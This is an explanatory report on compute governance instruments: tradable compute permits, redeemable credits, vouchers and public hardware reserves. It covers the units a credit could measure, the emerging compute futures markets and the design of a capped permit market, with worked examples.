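# Tradable compute credits and physical compute reserves as instruments for AI governance

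## What are compute credits and compute reserves?

Depending on the scheme, a compute credit permits its holder to use a set amount of computing power ("compute") for artificial intelligence (AI), entitles them to receive it from an issuer, or gives them public money to buy it. A compute reserve is a stock of AI hardware, or guaranteed access to such hardware, that a public body sets aside for a stated purpose. Both belong to compute governance, the branch of AI policy that works through compute rather than through rules about data or finished products. Governments already issue vouchers for computing time and run public machines for researchers, but tradable permits under a cap and tradable credits redeemable from a public reserve are still proposals.

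### Accelerators, training and running

An accelerator is a chip, often a graphics processor (GPU), that does many simple calculations at the same time. An ordinary central processor handles such parallel work less efficiently (Davies and Vipra, *Computing Commons*, Ada Lovelace Institute, 2025). The total arithmetic in a job is usually measured in FLOPs. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal places. Computing can also be measured in accelerator-hours, where one accelerator-hour is the use of one accelerator of a stated type for one hour. A chip that sustains 10¹⁴ operations a second does 3.6 × 10¹⁷ operations in an hour. A faster chip does more, and the same chip does fewer if its software leaves it idle part of the time.

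A model begins as a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In training, the developer passes huge amounts of text, images or other data through the model, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters step by step to improve the output. Running the finished model is called inference. It doesn't change the parameters. The model takes a question and produces an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The developer pays for a training run once, but pays for inference each time the model answers a question.

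Bornstein and Bedi (2026) estimate in *AI Cap-and-Trade* that the largest training runs use about 10²⁷ FLOP, while an average exchange of 750 tokens with a half-trillion-parameter model uses about 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. One such training run therefore uses as much compute as about 1.25 trillion exchanges. At 2.5 billion prompts a day, their figure for OpenAI, a year of answers uses about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the same order of magnitude as the training run. The model size is an assumption, and models that reason at length before answering probably use more compute per exchange.

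Training and running a model also need different hardware. Frontier training links thousands of accelerators to work as one computer, whereas a single copy of a finished model may need only a few dozen, according to Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Developers use their hardware for much more than final training runs. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and development and half to inference. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that final training runs took only a small share of research and development spending on compute at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. A rule that counted only final training runs would therefore miss most of OpenAI's compute use.

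### Why regulate compute rather than data or algorithms?

Sastry and colleagues made what became the standard case for regulating compute, though they credit Hwang with raising the idea in 2018. They start with the link between compute and capability. The compute used for notable AI systems grew 350-million-fold over thirteen years, doubling about every six months, while the compute a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years. Developers made up the difference by buying more chips, because larger training runs kept producing better models. Sastry and colleagues then argue that four properties make the hardware easier to govern than any other input to a model.

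Large AI facilities are detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s (the Nvidia accelerator that analysts often use as a yardstick) draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and a large data centre can cost several billion dollars. Satellite images will usually show the building but not what runs inside it. Sastry and colleagues concede that an owner could hide a facility underground or within another industrial plant.

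Compute is also excludable. Whoever has a chip can stop others from using it, most crudely by disconnecting it from the network. An algorithm can't be controlled this way once its inventor has published it. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed. Chips are rivalrous too, meaning that two people cannot use the same capacity at the same time. If they could, there would be nothing to ration and no point in a claim on hardware.

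Compute can also be measured, unlike the talent of a research team, because anyone with access can count chips, and each type has a known speed, memory and bandwidth. *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026) points out that cloud companies, which rent out computers over the internet, already track use to the GPU-hour. What the hardware achieves is harder to measure. One of Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts a year's growth in the capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, at 4.6 times, compared with 2.6 times for compute capacity itself. Regulators also depend on what developers choose to tell them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds no independent technical check on reported training compute in the European Union, the United Kingdom or the United States, which revoked its own reporting order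 in 2025.

Finally, the supply chain is concentrated. A single company, ASML, makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC of Taiwan fabricates roughly 90 percent of those chips, and three main firms remain in computer memory, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS. Chip design has opened up somewhat. Sastry and colleagues earlier put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre GPUs at over 90 percent, but at the end of 2025 Google held the most AI compute, mostly in chips of its own design, according to Epoch AI. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that four designers took over 90 percent by value of the advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory that went into chips that year. Ownership has become more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's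 AI compute in late 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. A regulator would have few firms to watch, but those firms would have considerable influence over the rules.

Sastry and colleagues rate compute high on all four properties, and data, algorithms and talent high on none. These ratings are judgements about feasibility and don't measure how much a control on compute would achieve. They favour intervening while a model is under development because copies of a finished model, including stolen ones, can run on modest hardware anywhere. But Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* that capability is moving to the later stage. Developers get more out of an existing model by letting it reason longer, sampling many answers or giving it tools, and they compress models until they fit on consumer machines. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP counts training compute and doesn't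 account for any of these techniques. Both arguments seem sound, which makes the regulator's task harder because the training run is easier to see but accounts for less and less of what a system can do.

Christoph himself writes that "Compute is not harm". A narrow model may be dangerous at small scale, which is why the revoked US order set its reporting threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences (10²³ operations against 10²⁶). Epoch AI thinks that most AI compute probably does not go to the frontier developers, so a cap on all of it would also fall heavily on firms that build nothing at the frontier.

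### Three instruments with one name

Sastry and colleagues use "compute credits" to mean a subsidy that researchers can spend with a cloud company. Other writers use the same term for a licence to compute, or for a claim on somebody's machines. The differences matter most when something goes wrong, as an invented example shows. Suppose a laboratory wants 100 accelerators for 100 hours, or 10,000 accelerator-hours. At a going rent of $3 per accelerator-hour, the job costs $30,000.

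A permit is a tradable permission to use or install a stated amount of compute under a cap, which is the total that all permits allow in a period. With a permit for 10,000 accelerator-hours, the laboratory may lawfully do the work, but it still has to find the chips and pay the $30,000. If chips run short, the permit remains valid, but the laboratory cannot run its job. If it drops the project, it can sell the permit. The issuer needs no hardware, only the authority to penalise those who compute without permission.

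A redeemable credit is a claim that the holder can exchange for computing time. When the laboratory redeems its credit, the issuer supplies 100 machines for 100 hours at no further charge. An issuer that owns no chips has to rent them at that point. If the rent has doubled, keeping the promise costs the issuer $60,000, and if no machines are available, it defaults. The laboratory's credit was therefore a claim on the issuer's finances, not on hardware. Such a shortage is plausible because, according to *Five Interesting Things about the White House AI Action Plan*, a commentary on US policy, specialist cloud firms build large clusters only after a big AI laboratory commits to at least three years, and the finished site has almost no capacity left for anyone else. Full backing, a rule that redeemable credits never exceed what the reserve can deliver on the promised dates, is meant to prevent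 such defaults.

A voucher is a subsidy that the holder can spend only on compute and usually cannot resell. If a laboratory has a $30,000 voucher, the government pays up to that amount of its cloud bill. If the price doubles from $3 to $6 per accelerator-hour, the voucher buys 5,000 hours instead of 10,000, and the laboratory bears the shortfall. The issuer owes only money, so it doesn't need to own any chips. India's national AI programme uses vouchers, according to Davies and Vipra.

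The instruments can also be combined. A laboratory with a voucher or a redeemable credit would still need a permit if a cap covered its work, because a claim on machines does not include permission to use them.

### Why would a government hold chips?

Of the instruments above, only the redeemable credit requires hardware to back it, but governments have other reasons to hold hardware, such as emergency supply. The White House's *National Strategic Computing Reserve Blueprint* (2021) drew on the experience of the COVID-19 pandemic's supercomputing consortium and proposed capacity that officials could activate in a national crisis. Lehane (2026) has since urged Congress to secure dedicated compute for national security, and compares it with the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the US government's stock of crude oil. He is chief global affairs officer at OpenAI, which sells models that would run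 on such machines.

Research access is the most common purpose in practice. Most of the existing public programmes that Davies and Vipra surveyed serve researchers. *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) uses the word "reserve" in this sense too, for CalCompute, a Californian plan for public computing. A separate purpose is to back compute credits already in circulation, much as metal once backed banknotes.

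The remaining purpose is to control who may use chips. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so the owners of that hardware have some leverage over even the largest developers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) assigns cloud companies four functions on this basis: securing valuable models against theft, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and enforcing rules by cutting customers off. A government with custody of accelerators, meaning physical and legal control of them and responsibility for their safekeeping, could do the same directly.

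One stock of machines will not easily serve all of these purposes. A thousand accelerators supply at most 8.76 million accelerator-hours in a year, and unused hours cannot be saved for later. Researchers want the machines in use, while an emergency planner wants them idle or occupied by users who must leave at short notice. Holders of redeemable credits want delivery on a fixed date, regardless of who they are, but an official who holds the chips to control their use wants the right to refuse delivery. If the reserve has issued credits for all 8.76 million hours, it has none left for an emergency.

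### Aims that pull against each other

Advocates of credits and reserves tend to promise several benefits at once. The table lists five aims, a measure that would serve each, and a side effect of that measure.

| Aim | A measure that serves it | What the measure may harm |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting risk | A tight cap on large training runs | Access, because scarce permits are dear |
| Cutting energy use | A reward for using fewer operations | Risk control, because each permitted operation yields more capability |
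| Widening access | Vouchers for small users | Energy use, and competition if the money goes to the largest cloud companies |
| Sharing income | An auction of permits | Access, because revenue depends on the price |
| Securing supply | Dedicated public hardware | Access, while chip production is short |

The conflict between saving energy and limiting risk is the least obvious of these. Bornstein and Bedi want a market that rewards developers for doing more with fewer operations. Their example is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that worked under US export controls on chips and, in their account, matched leading systems at a fraction of the cost. Such efficiency could save electricity, but it also weakens a cap on FLOP meant to hold back dangerous capability, because developers can build more capable systems under the same cap. Efficiency doesn't reliably save energy either. Bornstein and Bedi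 report that Google cut its emissions per prompt more than thirtyfold, while emissions from AI kept rising because people used it more. CNAS also finds that more efficient models have not reduced total demand for compute. Unlike a subsidy for efficiency alone, a binding cap could in principle stop that rebound.

Christoph would spend auction revenue on audit capacity and safety evaluation in countries that lack them. But Bornstein and Bedi note that many of the leading carbon markets, including those of the EU, China, California and South Korea, distribute allowances for free, largely to keep companies from moving to places with laxer rules. If governments gave away compute permits too, there would be no auction revenue to spend. A government that relied on auction revenue might prefer to keep permits scarce after the risk had fallen, or to sell too many when it was short of money.

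CNAS describes the allocation of AI chips in 2026 as zero-sum. A government that buys accelerators for a reserve therefore takes them from another buyer, possibly from the universities it hopes to help. Vouchers give more people money to bid for the same machines, so part of the subsidy may go toward higher rental prices. Both effects should weaken as new chip factories open, but TSMC's chief executive does not expect supply to meet demand before 2027.

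## What should one credit measure?

The laboratory in the earlier example held its credits in accelerator-hours, but a government could instead count arithmetic operations (FLOP), electricity or finished answers. The choice matters because a firm short of credits will economise on whatever the unit counts and use everything else freely. FLOP and accelerator-hours are already in everyday use, but all four are still proposals as units for tradable permits or redeemable credits.

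### Counting arithmetic

A developer can estimate the FLOP in a training run before it begins, at roughly six operations per parameter for each token of training data, and can check the total afterwards against the hardware's running time. There is no agreed standard for measuring it, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a US law journal, so two developers can honestly report different totals for the same model by counting different activities. Most published estimates cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from general data. The EU's AI Act counts every activity meant to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task) and making synthetic data.

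The counting rule would also change how developers work. To save memory, they often discard intermediate results and recalculate them later, which can add about a third to the operations their chips execute without changing the finished model. If credits measured executed operations, recalculation would become expensive, so firms would buy chips with more memory.

Measuring permits in FLOP also distorts firms' choice of numerical precision. A calculation counts as one FLOP whether it uses 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, although recent Nvidia chips do the 8-bit calculation about twice as fast. A firm short of FLOP permits would have no reason to prefer shorter numbers, and some reason to use longer ones to get more out of each operation. US export controls multiply a chip's speed by the length of the numbers in bits. Permits measured the same way would push firms toward shorter numbers instead.

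A FLOP count also leaves out where the chips are, how much memory and networking they have, and how long they sit idle or broken. A regulator has to get the count from the developer's logs. A firm under a FLOP limit would also look harder for better algorithms. By one estimate in the law-journal article, algorithmic improvements already have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months.

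### Counting machines

An accelerator-hour is easier to verify because the owner of the machines already meters it for billing. The meter runs whether or not the chip is doing useful work. If credits were counted in accelerator-hours, a firm would keep its chips busy, switch to lower-precision numbers and, above all, rent the fastest chips available. The unit therefore has to be tied to a specific chip, as it is in proposals for a currency defined by a benchmark hour. Otherwise, chip designers could help their customers by putting more silicon into each package. Nvidia's B200 already joins two large pieces of silicon and counts as one GPU.

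Hours on the same type of chip still differ in how the chips are connected and how reliably they run. A thousand H100s wired closely together can train a model that the same number spread over ten sites would train very slowly, if at all. Salmon (2025), in *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute*, reports that data-centre operators promise 99.999 percent uptime but might sell 99 or 98 percent if they could cut their power use when the grid is strained. Over a year, 99.999 percent allows about five minutes of interruption, and 98 percent allows about 175 hours. A company answering customers' questions would pay a good deal to avoid those 175 hours, while a researcher whose computing job can stop and restart might not care.

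Chip-equivalents would count different chips in a common unit. The regulator would pick a reference chip, as analysts do with the H100, and convert every other chip at a fixed ratio, so anyone with an inventory could calculate the total. The ratio is hard to choose because it depends on which aspect of performance is compared. By Nvidia's ratings, a B200 does 16-bit arithmetic about 2.25 times as fast as an H200 (essentially an H100 with more and faster memory), moves data to and from memory about 1.7 times as fast, and draws about 1.4 times the power. Arithmetic speed usually limits training, and memory speed often limits running a finished model, so no single ratio is right for both.

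Chip designers can work around a limit on arithmetic speed by giving a chip fast memory. Nvidia built the H20 for China when US export rules limited arithmetic speed. It has about a seventh of the H100's 16-bit speed but slightly faster memory, which makes it useful for inference. If the conversion table were based on arithmetic speed, firms would buy chips like the H20 and need few credits for them.

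### Counting electricity or output

A utility can meter a site's electricity without knowing anything about the computers inside. Megawatts measure the site's capacity, so a permit for work done would need to use megawatt-hours. Neither measurement shows what the machines are doing or how much of the power reaches them. The cluster of 20,000 H100s mentioned earlier draws at least 1.25 kilowatts per chip before cooling, although Nvidia rates the chip itself at 700 watts. Other processors, the network and the rest of the equipment use the difference. A firm short of megawatts would trim that overhead, buy more efficient chips and perhaps install its own generators, whose output the utility's meter would not record. Since each generation of chips does more work per watt, a fixed limit in megawatts would allow more compute every few years.

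Output is closer to what customers pay for. The US futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), mentions access to a stated volume of tokens as a possible basis for contracts in its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026). A company running a model can count its tokens exactly, but tokens differ greatly in how much compute they take to produce. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a model with half a trillion parameters uses about 10¹² operations per token and one with five billion uses about 10¹⁰. A firm short of token permits could move customers to larger models that need fewer words, or redefine its tokens so that each holds more text. A developer could also do any amount of training without a permit, because training serves no tokens to customers.

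Benchmark tasks, such as a fixed set of problems, come closer to measuring capability, and an independent tester can score the results. But developers can train for the test, and someone has to keep replacing the tasks as models become able to solve them.

### One job in five units

Suppose the laboratory's job takes 10,000 accelerator-hours on H200s. Nvidia rates the H200 at about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second and 700 watts, and the B200 at 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and 1,000 watts. Real jobs reach only part of the rated speed. If this one reaches 40 percent of it on the H200s, it uses 1.44 × 10²² FLOP (10,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second).

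The table compares that run with two runs of the same job on B200s. In one, the software also reaches 40 percent of the rated speed. In the other it reaches only 20 percent, as might happen when a firm moves old code to a new chip. The rents come from an index published by Ornn. According to the venture investor Tunguz, the index stood at $4.95 an hour for the B200 in late April 2026, $1.80 more than for the H200.

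| Unit | H200 at 40% | B200 at 40% | B200 at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP | 1.44 × 10²² | 1.44 × 10²² | 1.44 × 10²² |
| Accelerator-hours | 10,000 | 4,444 | 8,889 |
| H200-equivalent hours, by arithmetic speed | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Electricity for the chips | 7.0 MWh | 4.4 MWh | 8.9 MWh |
| Rent | $31,500 | $22,000 | $44,000 |

With well-tuned software, the B200 matches or beats the H200 in every row. With badly tuned software, the ranking depends on the unit. The B200 is still ahead by 11 percent in accelerator-hours, but the H200 is ahead on electricity and rent. In chip-equivalents, the job requires twice as many permits on the B200 as on the H200, because the unit is based on rated speed, which the job never reaches. FLOP permits give the laboratory no reason to prefer either chip. The electricity figures assume that every chip draws its rated power, as a limit on installed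 capacity would. A stalled chip draws less, and if the B200s averaged below about 790 watts while the H200s stayed at 700, the B200 would be ahead on electricity too.

The unit should therefore depend on the instrument's purpose. A cap meant to limit training runs probably has to count FLOP, because a cap in machine-hours or megawatts allows more computation as chips improve. It would also need written rules on precision, recalculation and the stages of development it covers. A redeemable credit should specify the chip, network, region and uptime, because the issuer has to provide a working machine. Electricity is the natural unit for an instrument meant to save energy, and a voucher can be denominated in money.

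### What have commercial markets learned?

Exchanges ran into the same problem in 2026, when several of them planned to list compute futures. A futures contract sets a price now for a later date, so both sides have to agree on what they are pricing. CME Group (2026), which runs large commodity exchanges in Chicago and New York, announced its plan on 12 May with Silicon Data, a company that tracks GPU prices. By the end of the month, Intercontinental Exchange (ICE) had announced contracts with Ornn, and Architect Financial Technologies had announced its own exchange (Larsen, Littman and colleagues, 2026, *Great Question. Let's Break It Down*). *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5* (Chmiel, 2026) reports that the three plans use different price benchmarks.

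CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy* describes one contract for the H100 and one for the B200. Each covers 730 GPU-hours, or one chip for an average month, so a one-cent change in the hourly rent moves its value by $7.30. CME would list contracts up to 36 months ahead and settle them all in cash.

Suppose a laboratory will need 100 B200s for a month and buys 100 contracts at $4 an hour. If the index is $5 when they expire, the laboratory receives $73,000. That covers the extra rent on its 73,000 GPU-hours if it can rent at the index price. If no machines are available, it has the cash but no compute. The CFTC expects most early contracts to settle in cash because delivering compute would be hard to organise.

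What a credit measures then depends on the index, and index companies can publish different but correct prices for an H100-hour because they use quite different data. Silicon Data's two indices for CME track on-demand rents at "neoclouds", the specialist firms that rent out GPUs, and exclude the largest cloud companies. Compute Desk (2026) uses private deals for bulk capacity that buyers reserve in advance. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes an hourly average that draws on large clouds, neoclouds, online marketplaces and surveys of contract prices. SemiAnalysis designed the weighting so that the average does not jump merely because the mix of sources has changed.

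In August 2026 the CFTC asked the industry whether any existing index was good enough to settle a futures contract. Its preliminary view was that compute may not yet be as interchangeable, standardised or liquid as the commodities that usually underlie futures. Most of the money moves through private deals that outsiders can't see, and some indices rely partly on rates that providers post themselves. The CFTC asked what would stop a provider from changing a posted rate, steering capacity toward or away from a marketplace that feeds the index, or holding back trades while the index company takes its readings. The size of the market is also uncertain. One estimate the CFTC cites values the services of the world's installed chips at $430 billion to $1.3 trillion a year. These problems don't rule out a futures market. The CFTC points to electricity as a precedent because, like compute, it can't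 be stored in commercial quantities.

CME's contracts had not started trading by early December 2026. CME Group (2026) had planned to launch them on 5 October, but on 21 September the CFTC extended its review to 9 November because the contracts raised "novel or complex" questions, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界 (*AI算力期货10月上市计划生变*, 2026). The agency received more than 100 responses to its questions (Srinivasan, 2026, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*). It has also decided on a delay of at least 60 days, which pushes US trading to early 2027 at the earliest, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed by the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 (*美期貨交易委員會延後核准算力期貨 交易所受挫*).

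Two other venues have moved faster. *Kalshi priced compute. OpenAI’s exposure may be different* (Smalera, 2026) reports that Kalshi, a US prediction market, launched weekly and monthly contracts on B200, H200 and A100 rents on 14 July. They pay out according to Ornn's index. *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures* (Bautzer, 2026) reports that CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, objected that the CFTC was taking a long time over his contract when Kalshi already offered something similar. The *Financial Times* report still lists Kalshi among the firms that only plan futures, so the July contracts are probably closer to bets on the index than to futures. On 3 December Compute Desk announced that cash-settled futures on four Nvidia chips had opened on a venue regulated in Cyprus, for professional members only. The company gave no trading volumes, and such a new market may well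 be thin.

Rents have moved enough to make firms want a hedge. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose almost 40 percent, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026. The B200 rose faster on Ornn's index, which tracks live rentals rather than year-long contracts. Tunguz reports that it went from $2.31 an hour in early March 2026 to $4.95 about six weeks later. He links such jumps to the release of new models, but his test is loose because it counts any release that came before a jump or at the same time.

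SemiAnalysis also found in early 2026 that on-demand capacity had sold out for every type of GPU. So in a shortage, when buyers most need the hedge, an index of on-demand rents may show a price at which nobody can rent a machine.

### Why let buyers bid on bundles?

Auctionomics, the company of auction theorist and Nobel laureate Paul Milgrom, has a different answer to the standardisation problem. With OneChronos, which builds electronic exchanges, it proposes a combinatorial auction, in which each buyer describes what it needs by bidding on bundles of items as well as single items.

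An invented example shows why this might suit compute. Suppose 100 machines are free for two consecutive blocks of 50 hours. Laboratory A needs an unbroken run, so it would pay $40,000 for both blocks and nothing for one. Laboratory B would pay $18,000 for the early block, and laboratory C would pay $25,000 for the late one. If the seller auctions the blocks one after the other, A may win the early block for just over $18,000 and then have to pay more than $25,000 to beat C. It would have spent over $43,000 on something worth $40,000. If it drops out instead, it has paid for a block it can't use. A cautious bidder might stay away, even when its project is the best use of the machines.

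A combinatorial auction compares whole packages. B and C together offer $43,000, so they win. If C would pay only $15,000, their joint offer falls to $33,000 and A gets both blocks. A doesn't risk ending up with half of what it needs in either case. The same method can handle substitutes. Salmon describes a buyer who would prefer B200s but would accept more hours on H100s for slightly less money.

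This flexibility makes the best allocation hard to compute and bids hard to write, because each extra item doubles the number of possible bundles. Salmon expects AI agents to turn plain-English requests into formal bids. Much of his evidence comes from the founders of the two companies, who would profit from the exchange. In September 2025 they were hinting that a launch was close but had given no date.

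A combinatorial auction could help a government allocate time on public machines, where users' needs differ. It would not supply the unit for a cap, because it prices bundles, while a cap needs a common measure to add up everyone's use.

### What can a price index do for a regulator?

A sound index of compute rents would mainly help a regulator set prices and payments. A government could use it to adjust vouchers when rents rise, to decide what to charge for time on public machines, or to set compensation when the issuer of a redeemable credit fails to deliver. A steep rise would also give some warning of a shortage. But the index would not show how much compute a particular firm used, or for what. Low rents don't imply low use, since rents may fall because better chips have arrived.

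Rental prices also reveal little about the largest users. When Google or Meta trains a model on its own machines, it pays no rent that an index could record. Smalera argues that the best-known private AI companies left the spot market years ago by signing long contracts. The big suppliers also have little reason to make prices clearer. In Semafor's *The future of AI is an AI futures market*, Don Wilson, whose trading firm DRW backs Silicon Data, says that the largest cloud companies benefit from opaque and bundled pricing. An index of spot rents therefore describes the costs of small and occasional buyers better than those of the developers a regulator would most want to watch.

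Using rental prices to set the exchange rate between chips would also be risky. In late April 2026 a B200 rented for 1.57 times as much as an H200, although it does arithmetic 2.25 times as fast. The gap between the two rents had recently widened from $0.28 to $1.80 an hour, though the chips had not changed. Under a cap that used the ratio of rents, an owner of B200s would have needed more permits to do the same work once the gap widened. A supplier whose prices feed the rental index would have a new reason to manipulate it, because a small change in a posted rate could alter the number of permits that its customers or rivals had to buy.

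## How would a capped market in compute permits work?

After choosing a unit, a regulator still has to decide which computing needs a permit, how many permits to issue, who receives them initially, and what to do about firms that compute without enough of them. No government has set up a market in compute permits, but three proposals from 2026 describe one in some detail. Christoph would cap high-stakes training runs, Bornstein and Bedi would cap the running of finished models, and a scenario called Plan A would cap the production of new chips and robots.

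### From covered activity to penalty

The regulator would first define which activity requires permits. Christoph proposes identifying high-stakes training runs by a compute threshold and other signs of capability. A threshold creates a jump in cost if permits must cover the whole run. Suppose a permit for 10²⁶ FLOP costs $40 million, and only runs larger than 10²⁶ FLOP need permits. A developer planning a run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP would owe $48 million, while one that stopped just below the threshold would owe nothing. Charging only for the compute above the threshold would remove the jump and reduce the bill to $8 million. The developer could still avoid that charge by splitting the run into two smaller ones, which Christoph lists among the problems his scheme would face.

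A rule about hardware has to distinguish AI chips from other chips. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Plan A addresses the risk that someone could assemble a large AI system from consumer hardware if production of that hardware rose sharply. If output looked likely to reach about twice its current level, the plan would bring consumer chips under the permit system, redesign them so that they can't train AI models, or exempt only the redesigned ones.

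The cap limits total compute use but doesn't limit the size of any single training run. Under a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, ten firms could each train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, or one firm could buy every permit and train a single model with 10²⁷ FLOP. A government worried mainly about the most capable model would need a separate limit on the size of a run or on how many permits one firm may hold.

Bornstein and Bedi would loosen the cap further by letting firms bank unused permits for later years, as carbon markets do. If all firms saved a fifth of their permits each year for four years, they could use 180 percent of the annual cap in the fifth year. Such a jump could defeat the purpose of a cap meant to delay very large training runs, though it may not matter much for a pollutant that accumulates slowly.

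The government then gives the permits away or auctions them, and firms trade them. An official registry has to record who holds each permit so that nobody can sell the same one twice. At the end of the period, each firm reports its compute and surrenders enough permits to cover it, and the registry cancels them. For training runs, collecting permits afterwards may be too late because the model already exists by then. A regulator would probably want to see enough permits to cover the developer's own forecast of the FLOP before a run starts, and settle the difference at the end.

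The fine for using compute without enough permits must exceed what the firm saved by not buying them, divided by the chance of being caught. If a permit costs $40 million and auditors catch one violation in four, the fine must exceed $160 million per missing permit. Christoph relies on random audits and escalating penalties, and doesn't expect anyone to monitor every run in real time. A firm that values the compute at more than the fine will still pay it, and total use will exceed the cap. The regulator therefore also has to make the firm hand over the missing permits later.

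### Two firms and ten permits

An invented example shows what trading adds. Let one permit cover 10²⁶ FLOP and let the government issue ten, enough for about one training run of the largest size that Bornstein and Bedi estimate. There are two developers, A and B. Their marginal benefit is the value of one more unit of compute, in millions of dollars, after they have paid for hardware, electricity and staff:

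- A's marginal benefit is 100 − 10a, where a is the number of units A uses.
- B's marginal benefit is 60 − 5b, where b is the number of units B uses.

Without a cap, each firm would use compute until another unit was worth nothing to it. A would use 10 units and B would use 12, for a total of 22. Under a cap of 10 units, the firms trade permits until one more unit is worth the same to both. Setting the value of another unit to A, 100 − 10a, equal to its value to B, 60 − 5b, with a + b = 10, gives a = 6 and b = 4. Another unit is then worth 40 to either firm, so the permit price is 40.

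Suppose the government had started by giving each firm five permits. Moving one permit from B to A raises A's total benefit from 375 to 420 and lowers B's from 237.5 to 200. If A pays 40 for the permit, A gains 5 and B gains 2.5. The trade adds 7.5 to the 612.5 that an equal split would have produced without it.

That is only about 1.2 percent. The cap has a much larger effect. Without it, the firms would have earned 860 between them, but under it they earn 620 even with perfect trading. The government gives up 240 of private benefit to prevent the use of 12 units of compute. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm those 12 units would have done, and the permit price contains no information about that.

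The example also rests on two simplifying assumptions. The first is that both firms accept the going price, although with only two traders either could hold out for a better one. The second is that each extra unit of compute is worth a little less than the one before, which is realistic for many uses but not for a training run that is useless until it is finished. If A had a project that needed eight units and was worthless with seven, A might buy six permits at 40 and then find that B would not sell two more. The combinatorial auctions described earlier are one way to avoid this problem.

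### Who gets the permits first?

The simplest way to give out permits for free is grandfathering, in which each firm receives permits in proportion to its past use. Bornstein and Bedi write a firm's allocation as γ × H, where H is the firm's historical level and γ is a factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks over time. Suppose developers A and B used 10 and 12 units in the year before the cap. With only 10 permits available, γ has to be about 0.45, so A receives about 4.5 permits and B about 5.5. A then buys about 1.5 from B.

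In an auction, the firms start with no permits and buy all ten. The table compares the methods, assuming that every permit sells for 40. Under every method, A ends with six permits and B with four.

| Method | Free permits (A / B) | A's net benefit | B's net benefit | Government revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 5 / 5 | 380 | 240 | 0 |
| Grandfathering | 4.5 / 5.5 | 362 | 258 | 0 |
| Auction | 0 / 0 | 180 | 40 | 400 |

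The method of allocating permits determines who gets a great deal of money, but it doesn't change who computes. The choice is therefore highly contentious, but a government can base it on fairness without making the market work less well. This holds only if firms can't influence their own allocation. If they know which year will serve as the baseline for grandfathering, they have a reason to use more compute that year.

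Grandfathering would also suit AI badly because the industry changes so fast. World compute capacity has been growing about 2.6-fold a year, so a baseline from two years ago would reflect an industry about a seventh of today's size. A firm founded since then would have to buy every permit it used, some of them from established competitors. Bornstein and Bedi add that, according to research on carbon markets, grandfathering encourages less investment in efficient technology than other methods do.

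An auction treats newcomers and incumbents alike, but everyone has to pay for permits before earning anything from the compute. Bornstein and Bedi object that AI companies would move abroad to avoid paying. They call this "AI leakage", after the carbon leakage that worries climate regulators, and would give permits away to prevent it. Free permits keep a firm in the country only if it loses them when it leaves. A developer that received a ten-year supply outright could sell it and move anyway.

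Benchmarking, the most common way of giving out free permits in carbon markets, avoids that problem because a firm has to keep producing to keep receiving permits. A steelmaker receives permits equal to the tonnes of steel it makes multiplied by a benchmark, the emissions the regulator allows for each tonne. California based its benchmark on 90 percent of the industry average, and other schemes base theirs on the most efficient tenth of producers. A mill that emits less per tonne than the benchmark can sell its leftover permits. But a mill that makes more steel also receives more permits, which weakens the cap. Bornstein and Bedi chose this method for AI.

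### Permits weighted by risk

Christoph's February 2026 scheme adds a risk weight, which multiplies the number of permits a developer needs for each unit of compute. Independent evaluators would assess the developer's safeguards and the potential for misuse, and developers with a good assessment would need fewer permits for the same run. Safety work, which Christoph considers largely discretionary today, would then directly cut a firm's costs.

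Suppose evaluators give developer A a weight of 0.8 and developer B a weight of 1.25, and the government still issues ten permits. A now uses compute until its marginal benefit equals 0.8 times the permit price, and B until its marginal benefit equals 1.25 times the price. If A uses a units and B uses b units, the permits run out when 0.8a + 1.25b = 10. The price falls from 40 to about 34.5, A's use rises from 6 units to about 7.2, and B's falls from 4 to about 3.4.

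Together the firms now use about 10.6 units of compute, although the number of permits hasn't changed. Some of the increase would occur even if nobody traded, because the old allocation of 6 and 4 needs only 9.8 weighted permits. The rest comes from the shift toward A, which gets 1.25 units of compute from each permit, while B gets 0.8. The cap now limits weighted compute rather than physical compute. To hold physical use at 10 units, the government would have to issue about 9.3 permits, a number it could calculate only if it knew both firms' demand for compute.

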